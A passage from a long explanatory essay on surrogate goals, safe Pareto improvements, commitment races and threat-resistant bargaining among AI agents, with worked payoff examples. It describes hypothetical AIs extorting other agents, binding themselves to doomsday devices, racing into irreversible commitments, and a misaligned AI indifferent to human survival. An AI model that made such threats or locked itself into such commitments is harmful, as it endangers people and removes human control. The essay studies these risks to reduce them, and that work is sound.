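Now suppose the target adds a surrogate goal that the threatener fully believes in. Let θ_O and θ_S be the threatener's payoffs from carrying out the threat against the original goal and the surrogate, respectively. Only the threatener knows these payoffs. The threatener threatens the surrogate if θ_S > θ_O. If p is the probability that the threatener carries out the threat and T is the harm to the original goal, the target gains p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O).

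Making the surrogate more attractive raises the last term, but it also lets the threatener demand more, because they lose less by carrying out the threat. Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of how two parties split a surplus, to find that the target's expected loss is α/2 times the average of θ_S − θ_O, counting negative differences as zero. The factor α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is.

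In his example, both payoffs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate's average is higher by μ, so the two threats are equally attractive on average when μ = 0. The chance of deflecting the threat is Φ(μ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second column below comes from this formula and the third from his formula for the loss. The last three columns show the target's net gain if α is 1 and the expected harm p × T is 0.5, 2 or 20.

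| μ | Chance of deflection | Loss of bargaining power (× α/2) | Net gain, harm 0.5 | Net gain, harm 2 | Net gain, harm 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.72 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.20 | −0.22 | 0.92 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 92% | 2.05 | −0.56 | 0.82 | 17.4 |

If the threatened harm is small, all three surrogates leave the target worse off. If it is moderate, the middle one is best. If it is very large, the target should choose the most attractive surrogate in the table and accept the worse bargaining position. Under these formulas, the optimal μ is 2 when p × T is about 4.4 times α, and 3 when it is about 16.5 times α.

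People with different values will want different surrogates. Someone who thinks an executed threat would be a moral catastrophe, many times worse than losing the resources at stake, will want a surrogate that deflects nearly every threat, even if it concedes more. Someone who thinks it only somewhat worse will accept deflecting fewer threats in order to concede less. They could agree to work on surrogate goals and still disagree about which one to build into an AI.

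The model starts once someone has decided to make a threat. It leaves out people who make threats only because the surrogate makes it so easy, so it probably understates the downside of a generous surrogate.

### Would anyone adopt one, and would threateners play along?

Even if every party is better off with an SPI than without it, they might not choose it. Oesterheld himself has pointed out this gap, and DiGiovanni restates it. The SPI in the Demand Game beats one default, in which both commissions play the original game as best they can, but it need not beat every other instruction a parliament could give. Suppose Aliceland can visibly bind its commission to demand the desert with an army. Bobbesia's best reply is to refrain, for a payoff of 0 instead of −3, and Aliceland gets 2. With the SPI, Aliceland might average only 1. Its parliament could accept that the SPI beats the default and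 still prefer to bind its commission.

One reply is to look for a change that helps the parties whatever they would otherwise have done, even if they would have made binding commitments. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) do this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Aliceland could keep its demand, and the SPI would affect only what happens if Bobbesia has made an incompatible one. The paper also lets the players assign probabilities to what others will do, and gives conditions under which each player would choose to take part. It assumes that the players commit independently, can check how each other's commitments would have responded to different ones, and don't expect anyone who refuses the SPI to bargain harder because of it. DiGiovanni lists all three among the assumptions that still need work. So the gap is narrower, but we can't take it for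 granted that self-interested agents will adopt SPIs.

I think the more serious problem for ordinary users is moral hazard.

Once burned money can't hurt Bob, he has a reason to make his agent tougher. If it refused 59% of threats instead of 30%, his expected loss would fall from $105 to about $62, and Alice would still expect to gain $2.50 by threatening. But Alice may anticipate this. If she ignores the surrogate and keeps threatening advertisements, Bob has to stay cautious, and she expects to gain $75. If Bob has already made his agent tougher by then, he loses about $298 on average, more than the $225 he would have lost without a surrogate.

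Bob might do this unintentionally if, over several years, he keeps whichever agents lose him the least money, since those would be the ones that refuse more often. DiGiovanni discusses a condition that would rule this out, which is that an agent makes the same demands it would have made had it known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part in the SPI. Oesterheld accepts that the problem is real, and DiGiovanni quotes him as saying that someone who plans to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years could spoil it by making many decisions differently in the meantime.

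The usual answer is to adopt the surrogate goal first and let the agent that has it make all later bargaining decisions. That agent does mind money being burned, so it has no reason to become reckless. This could work for an advanced AI that manages its own affairs for a long time, but it is harder for a company whose human owners can retrain or replace the agent every few months.

Threateners may also ignore a surrogate because they doubt that the agent cares about it. People usually infer what an agent cares about from what it does. As Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, an agent that often works to avoid death gives good evidence that it wants to survive, but a well-designed surrogate goal has almost no effect on everyday behaviour. The agent could prove that it cares by spending resources on the surrogate, but its owner would lose those resources. Letting others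 inspect the agent's goals directly would be better, and may be possible with AI systems. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs that rest on commitments others can verify after the fact.

Baumann argues that if a threatener ignores the surrogate, the target is no worse off, because it still cares about its original goal and responds to threats against that goal as it did before. This holds only if nothing else about the target has changed. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a version in which the agent also becomes less willing to give in to threats against the original goal, so that threateners have more reason to target the surrogate. If Alice then threatens advertisements, perhaps because she never heard about the surrogate, the agent is more likely to refuse and Bob is more likely to suffer the damage. A surrogate also can't help against someone who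 wants to hurt Bob for its own sake.

The agent also might not keep the surrogate. An agent that dreads platinum spheres has a reason to stop dreading them, or to add another surrogate to protect itself from threats to make them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, thought this was a fatal flaw. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its goals as they are, although he admits it isn't clear how to build this in.

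### Extortion in the near term

As AI agents take over purchasing, negotiation and customer service, other people's agents may try to extort them. Anyone concerned with the near-term effects of AI has reason to care about the resulting losses. The three-step method needs only a few extra prompts, so a company could add it to an existing agent cheaply.

But Bob has other ways to protect himself. Extortion is a crime in most places, so he can go to the police or sue. A hospital can back up its patient records, and a business can buy insurance. None of these require the extortionist to understand or believe anything about an AI's goals. Backups and policing can also reduce how much victims pay, whereas a surrogate goal is supposed to leave that amount unchanged. In the example above, $105 of Bob's original $225 loss came from giving in. If his agent gave in 95% of the time, the surrogate goal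 would save him only $20 out of $162.50.

Surrogate goals are a particularly poor fit for mass extortion. A criminal who sends the same threat to ten thousand companies won't study each company's agent to find out whether it objects to money being burned. The surrogate also works only if the criminal has no other use for the harm, and someone who threatens to publish stolen data may be just as happy to sell it.

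Surrogate goals have a better near-term case where the parties can't rely on police or courts to stop threats from being carried out, as in disputes between governments. There, an SPI like the one in the Demand Game could save a great many lives. But the parliaments in that example could see each other's instructions and knew that the commissions would follow them. Real governments rarely have such information or assurance, and a country that disarmed by mistake would get the −5 payoff. On near-term grounds, then, experiments like those of Oesterheld and colleagues are worth doing because they cost little and may show how agents respond to threats in general. For most commercial extortion, the money would probably do more good spent on ordinary security.

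### Threats that would kill everyone

For someone focused on extinction, a surrogate goal has value only if the threatened act would end humanity. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands 80% of the influence and has committed to setting off a doomsday device if the other refuses. If the other has committed to demanding half, everyone dies. An agreement to fall back on something less destructive would save them without either side lowering its demand.

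A human who threatened to kill everyone would usually die too, which makes the threat hard to believe. An AI that can run without people may not have this problem. Baumann also expects that the most effective threats against an AI that has learned to satisfy human preferences may be threats to kill people.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 10% and that one in fifty of those extinctions would come from an executed threat. A surrogate goal that deflected 76% of such threats would lower the total risk by about 0.15 percentage points. Someone who cares only about survival should take that reduction seriously if they believe the one-in-fifty figure. But a surrogate goal wouldn't reduce the risk from an AI that is indifferent to people and could kill them without threatening anybody.

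Surrogate goals raise a further difficulty when the threatener is itself a danger to humanity. A surrogate goal leaves the target as willing to give in as before. If giving in means handing over computing power or weapons to a hostile AI, people who survive the threat may still die from the concession. Someone who cares only about survival might therefore prefer an agent that gives in less often, even if the threatener might then carry out more threats.

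### What an executed threat costs a good future

A threatener threatens whatever the target cares about most. If an AI acts for people who want a flourishing civilisation across many galaxies, the natural threat is to destroy that civilisation rather than to create suffering somewhere else. So the upside-focused have their own reason to want surrogate goals for AIs that act on their behalf.

The strength of that reason depends on what the threat would destroy. The threatener uses as many resources against the surrogate as it would on the original threat, so those resources are lost to the good future either way. Suppose the future is worth 100, and a threatener would use up resources worth 1 to ruin a part of it worth 20. A surrogate reduces the loss from 21 to 1. Now suppose the threatener would instead use the same resources to create suffering that the upside-focused person counts as −1.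 The surrogate reduces the loss only from 2 to 1, so it is hardly worth adopting. A suffering-focused person might count the same suffering as −1,000 and would see the second threat as far worse than the first.

An upside-focused person should therefore ask how often powerful agents would threaten to destroy very valuable things using few resources, and how often they would follow through. They should also worry more than a suffering-focused person about threats that succeed, because each concession moves resources from people who want a flourishing future to someone willing to threaten it. A generous surrogate goal would make these concessions larger.

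The case also depends on what would happen without further work. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use SPIs by default, though he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, since people or early AIs might make commitments that rule them out. If there is an 80% chance that AIs would adopt good surrogates anyway, research can make a difference only in the remaining 20% of cases. As with the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, this could make the work a much lower priority for an upside-focused person even if it remains a suffering-focused person's top priority.

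## Who has reason to stop AIs from racing to make commitments?

Advanced AIs can use surrogate goals and other SPIs only if nobody has already made a commitment that rules them out. Bargainers often have a reason to make such commitments before the others do, because an agent that visibly binds itself to a demand leaves everyone else to choose between accepting the demand and fighting. If several agents hurry to commit, their demands may be incompatible, and by then none of them can back down.

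### Throwing out the steering wheel

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo set out the problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). His argument concerns agents that choose their actions purely by expected consequences. Such agents ignore history, including whether someone created their present options by behaving badly. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in and is unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves because, once a threat is in place, giving in has better consequences.

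Concern for reputation usually restrains AIs. Even a child who thinks only about consequences will refuse to give a bully her lunch money if paying would attract more bullies. But the restraint may fail if a single dispute matters enough, or if an AI doesn't expect many more disputes.

The game of Chicken shows what can happen then. Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. A driver who dares while the other swerves gets 10, and anyone who swerves gets −20 for landing in a hedge. If both dare, they crash and get −100 each. If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees it, his best option is to swerve, so she gets 10 and he gets −20. Bob could have done the same to her a moment earlier.

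Now suppose Alice hasn't seen Bob throw out his wheel, but he may have done it a second ago. If she waits, she expects him to commit first, which leaves her with −20. If she throws out her own wheel, she gets 10 if he hasn't committed yet and −100 if he has. Committing is better for her if the chance that he has already committed is below 30/110, or about 27%. So she would accept a one-in-four risk of a fatal crash to avoid being second, and Bob would too.

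Whether an agent commits "first", in Kokotajlo's sense, depends on how much each agent knows about the other when it decides, not on which decides earlier in time. An agent of the kind he describes will adapt to any commitment it learns about, so it has an incentive to make its own commitments before learning much. But the same knowledge would have helped it choose a sensible commitment. Each agent can gain by cutting its thinking short, even though all of them would gain if everyone thought for longer.

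In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs modify themselves, after only brief thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds what the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. Many years later they meet and fight an all-out war. If one formula gives the first AGI 55% of what they are dividing and the other gives it 50%, they may destroy far more than the disputed 5%, even though each is asking only for what it considers fair.

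People rarely fight over such things, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect less restraint from AGIs. An AGI might bind itself by editing its own code, whereas few people can make a resolution they are unable to break. Others may find an AGI's commitments easier to verify than a person's. It may also be harder to retaliate against, and it may not expect to live among many powerful agents who will remember how it behaved. Kokotajlo doesn't think disastrous commitments are the default outcome and isn't certain the problem is big, but he argues that the stakes justify giving it much more thought than it has received.

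### Why a promise to back down invites exploitation

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but neither can verify the other's move right away. Each could seemingly avoid a clash by demanding 60% and promising to lower the demand if the other has done the same. DiGiovanni considers this promise but replies that each AI may expect its rival to exploit it by demanding more.

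Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a conflict leaves each AI with 10. A firm AI demands 60 and never revises. A flexible AI also demands 60, but accepts the remaining 40 if it discovers that its rival is firm. Two flexible AIs split the resource evenly. An AI's payoffs are then:

| Own policy | Rival is firm | Rival is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 10 | 60 |
| Flexible | 40 | 50 |

This is another game of Chicken. An AI does better by being firm if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that its rival is flexible. A firm AI can also demand 85 instead of 60 if it knows that its rival will accept whatever is left.

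Agents are less likely to clash if they have time to discover the conflict before their commitments bind. *Boomerang*, the source of the payoffs for Alice and Bob above, proposes a shared registry where commitments become binding only after a fixed period, such as a minute. Before the period ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the agent that registered later may make its decision depend on the other's.

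Suppose Alice registers a commitment to dare one second into the game, and Bob registers his a second later, before hearing about hers. When he learns that he was second, he submits "withdraw if Alice keeps hers". Alice keeps hers, so she gets 10 and he gets −20. Without the registry, both would have crashed. A further rule lets them use the remaining time to find an outcome that is better for both. For example, they could both stop their cars, with Bob publicly conceding that Alice is the braver driver and paying her 1, which leaves her with 11 and him with −1.

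Agents would still race to register first, though clashes would do them less harm. The main difficulty is that an agent that expects to register second has a reason to commit by other means before the registry can help anyone. The proposal relies on enough agents using the registry to make commitments elsewhere disadvantageous or less credible. *Boomerang* describes this as the hardest part of the proposal.

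### Programs that read each other

A more ambitious idea is to let commitments depend directly on each other. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and chooses an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to one that defects, because the other player's program would then defect too.

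This works well when everyone agrees on the best joint outcome, but less well when they disagree about who should get what. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first principal gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, while the second gets 1 from slot 1 and 3 from slot 2. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and both get nothing if the assistants name different slots. Suppose each assistant believes that the other has probably submitted a program that insists on its own favourite slot but yields to any program that never budges. Each then submits a program that never budges, and there is no meeting. Being able to read each other's code doesn't prevent this, because both assistants have already chosen their programs.

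Programs can also help when the obstacle to peace is secret information. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), two countries are close to war over territory. The first offers a split without knowing whether the second has a strong army. The second could let inspectors verify its strength, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Suppose the first country would gain 5 from a surprise attack on the weak point and lose 8 from an attack on the wrong site. Without an inspection it has to guess, so an attack is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 8 = −1.5, and it leaves both sites alone. After an inspection it can attack the right site and gain 5. The second country therefore refuses to be inspected, and if its army is strong, it may end up in a war that proving its strength would have prevented.

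DiGiovanni and Clifton propose disclosing secrets only to a program that has committed to disclose in return and to play its part in an agreed deal. Anyone who submits a different program learns nothing and faces punishment. They prove that the players can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. These include efficient outcomes that the players otherwise couldn't reach because they would lie about their secrets.

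Programs with conditional disclosure can sustain both a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split. This is a problem for commitment races because the proof assumes that everyone has correctly anticipated which split they will use. Conditional disclosure can remove private information, one of Clifton's causes of conflict, but agents may still commit to incompatible deals.

### Agreeing on what happens if bargaining fails

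SPIs change what happens when the agents' demands clash, without requiring the agents to agree on a fair split. In DiGiovanni's example from the previous section, two AIs demand 50% and 80% of the influence over a successor, and the doomsday device goes off.

Each AI could instead submit a renegotiation program, which contains its original program and first checks whether the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, it runs the original. If so, it makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash, it proposes a fallback, which both sides adopt if their proposals match. In this case, the AIs still demand 50% and 80%, but both propose competing for control of the successor without doomsday devices, so they still fight but don't use the devices.

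Simulated conflict goes further and replaces the whole fight. The parties bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and honour the result. A simpler version is a lottery that gives each side the contested territory with the probability that it would have won the war. In the reservoir dispute, going to court was worth 30 units to each water company. If they instead drew lots and honoured the result, failing to agree would be worth 50 to each.

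DiGiovanni mentions single combat and counting coup, the Plains Indian practice of winning honour by touching an enemy in battle, as historical precedents, but notes important differences. The loser of a simulated war must have no way to start a real one, and both sides must accept the odds. Those odds may depend on military secrets, so a simulated war may need something like conditional disclosure first. Moral hazard is also a problem, because companies that demand more once failure does less damage will need the lottery more often.

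### When would each side take part?

Even if these programs exist, an AI still has to prefer using one. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each player chooses the program with the highest expected payoff, given its possibly mistaken beliefs about the other player's program. They show that adding renegotiation to a program never lowers that expected payoff, provided the player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

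If the other program can't renegotiate or proposes a different fallback, both sides do what they would have done anyway. If the proposals match, both do at least as well as before. So a player that prefers to renegotiate when it has nothing to lose will always add the ability to renegotiate.

The players might still disagree about the fallback, just as they disagreed about the original deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the set the other program names. If the sets overlap, an agreed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. A player can safely include fallbacks that raise the other side's payoff only to what it would get from its least favourite efficient deal (a deal is efficient if no alternative makes one side better off without hurting the other). These fallbacks are no better for the other side than conceding completely,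 so they give it little reason to bargain harder.

If both players do this, each gets at least its own minimum. In the meeting example, the minimum is 1 for each principal, so the assistants would choose slot 3 or something better. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé et al., 2024) applies the result to two countries dividing a territory worth 100, where war would give each a payoff of -50. Each country's least favourite efficient deal is to give up the whole territory, for a payoff of 0. If both countries use this approach, each therefore gets at least 0 instead of losing 50.

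In the reservoir dispute, the same result guarantees no improvement, because surrendering all the water is worth 0 to a company and going to court is already worth 30. The guarantee is useful only for conflicts that are worse than surrender. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't be strengthened without further assumptions, since an optimistic player may refuse to offer any better fallback in the hope of getting its favourite deal.

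The conditions are demanding. In addition to the assumptions in the previous section, the players have to know each other's payoffs and be able to read each other's programs exactly. The researcher Lukas Finnveden also found a gap in the argument. In the published version, a player offers its safe fallback even to a rival that responds by becoming stingier about its own fallbacks. That rival then has little to lose by being stingy, so the belief that nobody will punish the offer is questionable. The likely fix is to withhold the fallback from such rivals. DiGiovanni wrote in 2026 that this looked straightforward but that he and his colleagues still had to confirm it.

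### The 2026 agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's three-part research agenda on SPIs in April 2026. It starts from the worry that people or early AIs will accidentally make SPIs impossible, which DiGiovanni calls locking them out.

The first is to test current models. Researchers would look for models that recommend irreversible commitments, including when a user asks for them, or that fail to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable. They would also check whether models misunderstand what an SPI is, or rush a high-stakes decision when they have time to investigate alternatives. The tests would start with conversations, then move to negotiations between agents, and then to simulated diplomacy. A follow-up guide, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior & reasoning*, explains how to start and which failures are unambiguously bad. DiGiovanni wants to focus on clear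 mistakes because changing a model's bargaining behaviour more broadly could do harm.

The second part covers how a lock-out could happen. AIs might keep the technical ability to use an SPI but lose the incentive. For instance, one side may refuse to take part because of the moral hazard described in the previous section. An AI could address this concern by demanding the same amount whether or not its rival takes part. But it might demand 60% in both cases, when it would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that its rival would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether AIs also need to avoid this kind of increase. If AIs do need to avoid it, adopting surrogate goals too late is more likely to lock out SPIs.

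AIs could also lose the ability to adopt surrogate goals. DiGiovanni imagines developers who set a seemingly prudent rule that an AI may not change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when consulting a human is impossible. The agenda proposes to collect such cases, turn them into a checklist if possible, and persuade AI companies to take precautions that require little effort.

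The last part prepares for AI systems to do some of the research. It includes a benchmark of tasks such as proving results about SPIs and finding errors in arguments about them. DiGiovanni plans to keep the benchmark internal for now, because training models on it could improve their general reasoning.

Readers can follow the case for this work without a suffering-focused view. DiGiovanni argues from "catastrophic cooperation failures between powerful AIs", and his examples involve attempted takeovers, doomsday devices and wars. But the case depends on the stakes being very large. He expects AIs to use SPIs by default, and argues that it's worth making this even more likely because the conflicts could be so bad. How bad they are depends on the reader's values. In the example of the developers' rule, the exception for surrogate goals takes effect after humanity is dead. Someone who cares only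 about human survival would see no value in it, but someone worried about suffering would still want the surviving AIs to avoid executing threats.

### Would better reasoners avoid the race?

Some people think commitment races are just a symptom of bad decision theory. Bob swerves because he takes Alice's missing steering wheel as a fixed fact and does the best he can. An "updateless" agent would instead follow whichever policy looked best before it learned anything about Alice. If that policy is never to reward people who throw out their steering wheels, and Alice can predict this, she gains nothing by throwing hers out.

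But being updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, as Kokotajlo points out, so agents may race to become updateless. An updateless agent also depends on the beliefs it started with. If it initially thought that fewer than 27% of drivers would dare, its best policy in the example above was to dare, and it will still dare against another driver who is daring. Two agents can still crash even if neither can be exploited because they never give in to threats.

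Superintelligent agents might not want to study each other carefully enough to avoid this. DiGiovanni, citing the researcher Martín Soto, writes that an agent may choose to ignore detailed information about its rivals because responding to it could make the agent easier to exploit. The agent needs to learn about its rivals to avoid a clash, but may lose bargaining power by learning. Macé and colleagues add that even extremely capable agents could start from different beliefs, or take different shortcuts when they can't compute everything, and so fail to settle on the same deal.

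*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), by contrast, argues that superintelligent agents are under little time pressure, because they can refuse to look at each other's commitments until they have finished thinking about their own. It also proposes a rule to limit the damage if their demands overlap. Suppose two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small disagreement wastes only 6% of the pie.

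Larger disagreements destroy much more of the pie. If both agents claim c%, each gets (200 − 3c)% under the rule. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, both claim 60%, so each gets 20% and they destroy the other 60%. If both claim 67% or more, nothing remains. So the rule works well only if the agents already nearly agree about what is fair.

The author later found another problem and called it potentially fatal. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any rival that had made an extreme commitment without knowing about the exception. Because such a rival couldn't have been responding to the exception, adding it seems to have no downside. But if agents adopt it, extreme commitments made in ignorance become advantageous again. The author now claims only that the rule may stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

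None of this shows that superintelligent agents would fall into commitment races. They might discover a solution that no one has found so far, and people manage to live together without having solved the problem in theory. But, as with the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, a solution found later would not undo commitments that people or early AIs had already made.

### Can today's agents bind themselves?

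The near-term case depends on whether deployed AI agents can make commitments that their owners can't easily undo. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that systems of the time could not achieve the kind of transparency and commitment in their model. The experiments by Tewolde and colleagues and by Wyse and colleagues, described earlier, show language models cooperating through contracts, but in games where the researchers' software enforced them.

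An agent with access to real money could use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically when certain conditions hold. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts as a way to make one party's commitments depend on another's. They also point to climate negotiations, where a country could pass a bill that takes effect only if other countries pass similar ones. Tools for conditional commitment therefore don't require AGI. But these examples don't show how often deployed agents use such tools or whether any have raced to do so, and the near-term case needs evidence of both.

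Suppose two purchasing agents each lock up a deposit that the agent will lose if it settles for a worse price than it stated. If the stated prices are incompatible, the companies lose a sale and perhaps the deposits, though their managers can still call each other and arrange a different deal. The risk of these losses is a reason to limit how much money an agent can lock up without approval, or to require a waiting period like the one in *Boomerang*, but it is a weak reason to fund research on programs that read each other's code.

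The tests of current models are easier to justify because they could be useful even if no AI can bind itself. A union leader or defence minister who asks a chatbot for negotiating advice can issue an irreversible public ultimatum without using a blockchain. If models often recommend such ultimatums without mentioning the risk of a clash, developers can fix an existing problem with little effort.

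### Doomsday devices and automated retaliation

For someone focused on extinction, a commitment race matters if it could end in a war that kills everyone. The most direct route is for a government to give an AI control over retaliation so that enemies will believe its threats. Two governments might do this with different ideas about what counts as an attack. One might program its system to retaliate if it loses a satellite, while the other treats destroying a satellite as an acceptable warning. Neither could then stop its system in time, even if both would have been willing to compromise.

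The guarantee from DiGiovanni and colleagues seems to suit this case well, because nearly every government would rather concede than see everyone die. But it requires each side to read the other's program, and armed forces have strong reasons to keep theirs secret. Conditional disclosure could help in principle, though governments would need to be confident that the disclosure program had no backdoor. In the near future, keeping people in control of retaliation would be much simpler.

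A misaligned AI that sees no value in any future it doesn't fully control would consider surrender no better than destruction. The guarantee would give it nothing it wants, so it would have little reason to accept a fallback without a doomsday device. This research could therefore reduce the risk of extinction from rival AIs that each have something to lose, but it would do much less about an AI with nothing to lose, or one strong enough to kill people without bargaining. It is unclear how much of the extinction risk comes from rival AIs with something to lose, and evidence about how governments plan to use AI in deterrence would help answer that question.

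### Bargains that nobody can reopen

People who hope for a very good long-run future have another reason to worry about commitment races. Even if a race ends peacefully, whoever committed first may end up controlling most of the future, and that could easily be whoever thought least about what the future should contain.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a careful AI that shares our values bargains with a hasty one that doesn't. The future is worth 100 to us if the careful AI controls all of it, 0 if the hasty AI does, and a proportional amount if they divide it. Because the careful AI stops to think, it commits first only 20% of the time, and then gets 80% of the future. It commits second 60% of the time and gets 20%. The other 20% of the time, the two AIs clash and destroy everything. On average, the future is worth 0.2 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 28.

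Suppose the AIs adopt an SPI that replaces each clash with a fair lottery for the whole future. Each clash is then worth 50, which raises the average by 10, to 38. If something prevented the race and led to an even split, the future would be worth 50. In this example, the SPI achieves less than half of the possible gain because it leaves both sides' demands unchanged. DiGiovanni considers this an advantage because an intervention that doesn't shift bargaining power is less likely to backfire or meet resistance. But the SPI also preserves the hasty AI's head start, which should matter to an upside-focused person.

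The two remedies are equally good for someone who cares only about survival and assumes that people survive unless the AIs clash. Both remove the 20% chance of a clash, and this person doesn't care how the future is divided. A suffering-focused person would mainly care whether the AIs carry out threats in a clash, and could support the SPI solely to prevent that.

Kokotajlo suggests that if an AGI with good values fought agents with other values across the universe, we might wish we had built one that only wanted paperclips. This makes sense if the fights would create something worse than an empty future, such as suffering inflicted to punish the AGI for caring about others. If the fights would only waste resources, an upside-focused person should prefer the AGI with good values, even if it fights often, because it would use some of what it wins for things worth having.

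Upside-focused people therefore have good reason to support work on commitment races, but they should give more weight than the 2026 agenda does to slowing the race. This could mean waiting periods, or agreements among developers not to let early AIs make permanent commitments about resources that nobody can yet reach. Such measures may be harder to achieve than SPIs, since a developer that expects to commit first would have to give up its advantage.

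## Is bargaining that does not reward threats worth having for the sake of a good future?

Surrogate goals and other SPIs make failed bargains less harmful, but they don't change what each side demands, so a successful threat still benefits whoever makes it. Other research aims to change the bargaining itself, so that an agent gains little by becoming able to hurt others. This matters particularly to people who hope for a very good future, because they may have to share it with people or AIs who want something else. Under standard theories of bargaining, a larger share goes to those who can do more damage to others while losing less themselves.

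### How standard theories reward threats

In 1950 John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains from a deal. The rule starts from the threat point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. Esteban and Sakovics describe the threat point as the outcome of a presumably wasteful interaction after the disagreement. If the threat point gives the two sides d₁ and d₂, Nash's solution is the deal (x₁, x₂) that maximises (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂).

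In the reservoir dispute, going to court is worth 30 units to each water company, so the solution is an even split of the 100 units. Suppose the first company becomes able to disable the second's pumps if talks fail, and that doing so would lose the first company 5 units and the second 25. The threat point moves to 25 and 5, and the product of the two companies' gains is largest at a 60 to 40 split, where each gains 35. The first company's share rises by 10 units even though it never carries out the threat. In a dispute like this one, a threat raises the threatener's share by half the difference between what the other side would lose and what the threatener would lose if the threat were carried out.

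The second company can respond by acquiring the same ability. Failed talks would then leave both with nothing, and the solution would return to an even split. Neither company would have gained, but a breakdown would destroy all 100 units of value instead of 40.

Other theories have the same feature. The CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive", applies to games in which the players can pay each other. It splits a game into a cooperative part, where the players share the largest total they can reach, and a competitive part, where each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes the version for larger groups, in which two coalitions each try to maximise the same kind of difference, so hurting a rival by one unit is as good as gaining one. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) shows that Nash's solution is the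 only one that satisfies a similar decomposition and doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each side's payoffs.

One alternative is to treat a threat as a limit on acceptable deals, not as the starting point for dividing the gains. Ray and Vohra (2024) do this for threats by coalitions. Suppose three companies can share 90 units if they all agree and get nothing if no one does, but two of them could get 50 from a separate deal. An even split gives that pair 60, so their threat to leave changes nothing. If the pair could get 70 on their own, they would receive 70 and the third company 20. If the 70 were the starting point, the pair would also get half of the remaining 20.

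### Paying only for a real sacrifice

The ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, proposed in 2022, goes further. Calculating it requires a list of each player's possible actions and how much money every combination of actions is worth to each player.

Suppose Bob's factory is upstream of Alice's fishery. Bob chooses how to run the factory, and all Alice can do is pay him.

| Bob's choice | Bob gets | Alice gets | Total |
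|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty process | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Clean process | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Dump waste to hurt Alice | 38 | −62 | −24 |

If Bob could only choose between the first two processes, the CoCo value would give him 55 and Alice 35. The option to dump waste raises his share to 95 and leaves Alice with −5, so she would pay him 65 to run the clean process. The ROSE value is 40 for Bob and 50 for Alice whether or not he can dump waste. Alice pays him 10, which is what he gives up by switching from the dirty process to the clean one.

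The general calculation for two players has three steps:

- Suppose Alice moves first. For each of her actions, take the largest total that Bob's response could produce, and subtract what Bob would get by responding purely in his own interest. Her "initiative value" is the largest result, here 90 − 40 = 50.
- Do the same for Bob. If he runs the dirty process, the total is 60 and Alice gets 20 without a deal, so his initiative value is 40.
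- Give each player half of the largest possible total, and then add half of the difference between that player's initiative value and the other's. Alice gets 45 + 5 = 50 and Bob gets 45 − 5 = 40.

Players may also randomise over actions, and with more than two of them the calculation averages over every order in which they could move.

Suppose Alice now has a button that destroys 1,000 of Bob's payoff whatever he does. Pressing it would lower both the total and what Bob could get for himself by 1,000. Because the difference between the two stays the same, the button gains Alice nothing, and this is the sense in which the ROSE value resists threats.

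In cases like the factory, where only one player can act, it is also the only solution that meets five fairly natural conditions: nobody gets less than they could guarantee alone, no value is wasted, duplicate options make no difference, extra options never hurt the player who acts, and the outcome stays the same if players can destroy payoffs without losing anything themselves.

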